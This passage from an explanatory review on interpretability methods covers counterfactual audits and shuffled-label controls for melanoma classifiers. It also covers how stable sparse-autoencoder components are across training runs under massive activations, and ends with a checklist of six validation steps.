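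The researchers then paired each image that had a high score for the target sign with a control that had a low score, the same diagnosis and similar scores for the other six signs. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target sign and by no more than 0.158 in any other sign. The researchers trained four such classifiers for each of four signs, and the counterfactual audit identified the target sign in all 16.

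Concept activation vectors, the older technique for testing known concepts, identified the target in only 11 of the 16 controls. They failed for all four Vision Transformers and one ResNet-50. The controls are not independent, because the four for each sign share the same image pairs. The failures also come mostly from one architecture, although CLIP's image encoders use it. Concept activation vectors also passed the faulty veil control, because their example images were chosen using the same poor veil scores as the control's labels.

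Part of the problem is that the technique measures the share of images for which a small step along the concept's direction would raise the output. Only averaging and a linear classifier follow the last layers of a ResNet-50, so the gradient there is the same for every image and each run gives a share of exactly 0 or 1. The same happens with a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings if one measures the gradient at the embedding. Act×Grad avoids this because it multiplies the gradient by an activation that differs between images.

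A method can also pass the matched controls but mislead on real classifiers. Rahman and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each classifier's logit from the signs measured in real photographs. It identified all 16 targets but disagreed with the counterfactual audit on real melanoma classifiers. The regression gave blood vessels the largest weight in all six classifiers tested, while the generated images pointed to pigmentation. Matching had removed most of the correlations between signs that make a regression unreliable. Controls therefore need to include the difficulties expected in the real case, such as these correlations.

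The generated images have weaknesses too. Raising the pigmentation value increased the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations but the measured pigmentation by only 3.2. Changing the blood vessels also reduced other signs, which partly hid the vessels' effect. About four fifths of the generator's images fell outside the normal colour range of real photographs before Rahman and colleagues corrected its colours. An edit meant to change one property can change several, so one should measure its effect on the image before interpreting the classifier's response.

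### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Matched controls show whether a method finds a target that exists. To see what it finds when there is no target, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers can't have learned anything general about melanoma, but their outputs still change when an image changes.

The usual significance test nevertheless showed a positive effect in 13 per cent of the cases examined. It compared many generated images for one fixed classifier, so it could show that this classifier reacted consistently, but not that the reaction was related to melanoma. The rule for passing a control also accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. Pigmentation is a large visual change, and 11 of the 18 responded to it more than to the other three main signs.

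The scale of the outputs can hide this problem. The first shuffled classifier's logits barely varied between real photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the other classifiers. Its largest response was only 2.3 per cent of the typical largest response among melanoma classifiers, so it seemed to pass easily as a negative control. Dividing each response by its classifier's standard deviation raised the 2.3 per cent to 47 per cent.

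On this common scale, pigmentation's effect averaged 1.01 in the real melanoma classifiers, above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones (0.88). The difference is modest, and with 18 shuffled classifiers the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053. The stronger evidence is that pigmentation raised the logit in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and in all six trained on another. The effect of regression structures, areas where a lesion has faded, looked strong in the first dataset but appeared consistently in only one of the six classifiers trained on the second.

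Rahman and colleagues also propose a stricter score: the target's effect minus the largest effect of any other sign, divided by the standard deviation of the logits. It separated every matched control for pigment network and blood vessels from the shuffled classifiers, and seven of the eight for pigmentation. The controls for regression structures scored close to zero, although they had passed the earlier rule. They devised this score after seeing their data, so it needs testing on new data.

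The same comparison would be much easier for a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings. The embeddings stay fixed, so one could train 999 classifiers on shuffled labels and calculate the relevance of component 2703 in each. If its relevance were lower in all 999 than in the real classifier, the p-value would be 0.001.

### Whether another SAE finds the same component

A component may affect the output and still be an SAE artefact that a second training run would not reproduce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of the components in one SAE for the language model Llama-3-8B recurred in a second SAE trained on the same data.

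Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs on ten language models with k = 64, the value used for CLIP. They counted a component as shared if the other SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Between 44 and 68 per cent of components were shared, depending on the model and training method. Chance can't explain matches this close, because the best match among 30,000 random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13.

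A pattern can be real even without a match. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the spaces spanned by groups of components recur much more reliably than the individual components. One SAE might divide redness into "red" and "pink", while another divides it by brightness. Testing the group would then make more sense than testing either component alone.

Another approach is to limit what the SAE can learn. Archetypal SAEs, a variant developed for vision models, build each direction from weighted averages of real data vectors so that separate training runs should learn similar directions. Dreyer and colleagues trained only one SAE for each CLIP model, so it's unknown whether component 2703 would appear in another run.

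### When the largest effects are the least stable

In several language models, Delisle and Tan found that the components with the largest effects on predictions were less likely to recur in a second SAE than components chosen at random. They ranked components by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in the second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

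The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the internal vector. They can be so large that up to 99.9 per cent of the variation between vectors lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE could represent this direction with one component, but it can also combine several components that point only partly along it, as long as their other parts cancel out.

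Suppose the dominant direction is the first of three axes and the SAE must represent the vector (6, 0, 0). One solution uses the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 5. Another uses (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) with the same activations. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but each direction from one solution has a cosine of only 0.36 with each direction from the other, so none of the components count as shared.

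Removing the first component from the first solution leaves (3, −4, 0), which has turned by 53 degrees and has a large value on an axis where the original had none. The removal has a large effect because it breaks the cancellation, even if the component doesn't represent anything by itself. In the four models where Delisle and Tan examined this, removing only the part of a component at right angles to the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

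The top-k rule doesn't discourage such solutions, because it limits the number of active components but not their size. In the example, a single component pointing along the first axis would need an activation of 6, while the pair needs 10 in total. A small penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the single component. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

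For an existing SAE, one can exclude from the ranking every component whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 3.92 per cent of the components, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred. Alternatively, one can remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models with the problem, this raised top-50 recurrence to between 73 and 99.5 per cent.

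It isn't clear how far this affects CLIP. In DINOv2, a single direction accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variation between patch tokens in a middle layer, but Delisle and Tan tested only reconstruction in that model, not whether important components recurred. *From What to How* also trained its SAEs on patch tokens, including CLIP's outlier tokens, but its loss scaled every vector to length one, which should limit the outliers' influence. For one GPT-2 SAE, a similar normalisation almost eliminated the gap between the total error and the error outside the dominant direction.

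The problem also varies by layer. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the middle layers but only 11 per cent in the last. There, 96 per cent of the top 50 components recurred without any correction. The problem may also be small at the last layer for CLIP's class token. One can check this in minutes by calculating the first principal component of $h$ over a set of images.

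### A minimum set of checks

These results suggest six checks before anyone concludes that a model relies on a flagged component:

1. Remove the component exactly, and divide the effect by the standard deviation of the model's outputs on real images. For a trained classifier, compare the result with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. A text prompt has no training labels to shuffle, so the comparison there would have to use unrelated prompts.
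2. Measure how much of the variation in $h$ lies along its first principal component. If that share is large, a component with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more to this direction needs separate treatment. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions average about 0.001.
3. Train at least one more SAE from a different starting point and look for a match. If there is none, test the group of components that covers the same pattern, or drop the component and test only the visible property.
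4. Edit images to change the named property, and make a comparable edit to a different property. Check that the component's activation changes as expected, then reset the component to find out how much of the effect passes through it.
5. Run the whole search on a classifier with a planted shortcut, using an inspector who doesn't know what the shortcut is. The shortcut should occur together with other features, as real ones do. Run the search on a sound classifier as well, to see how many false alarms it gives.
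6. After any correction, repeat the image edits and test the model on data from another source. Accuracy on clean images isn't enough, because it also rose in the pruned VGG-16, which remained sensitive to red.

The first two checks need no new images or SAEs, so they are practical for every component on a shortlist. The fifth tests the search procedure, and one run can apply to many components if the kind of model and the scoring rules stay the same. The image edits take the most work per component, and they are the only check that tests whether the component's name is right.
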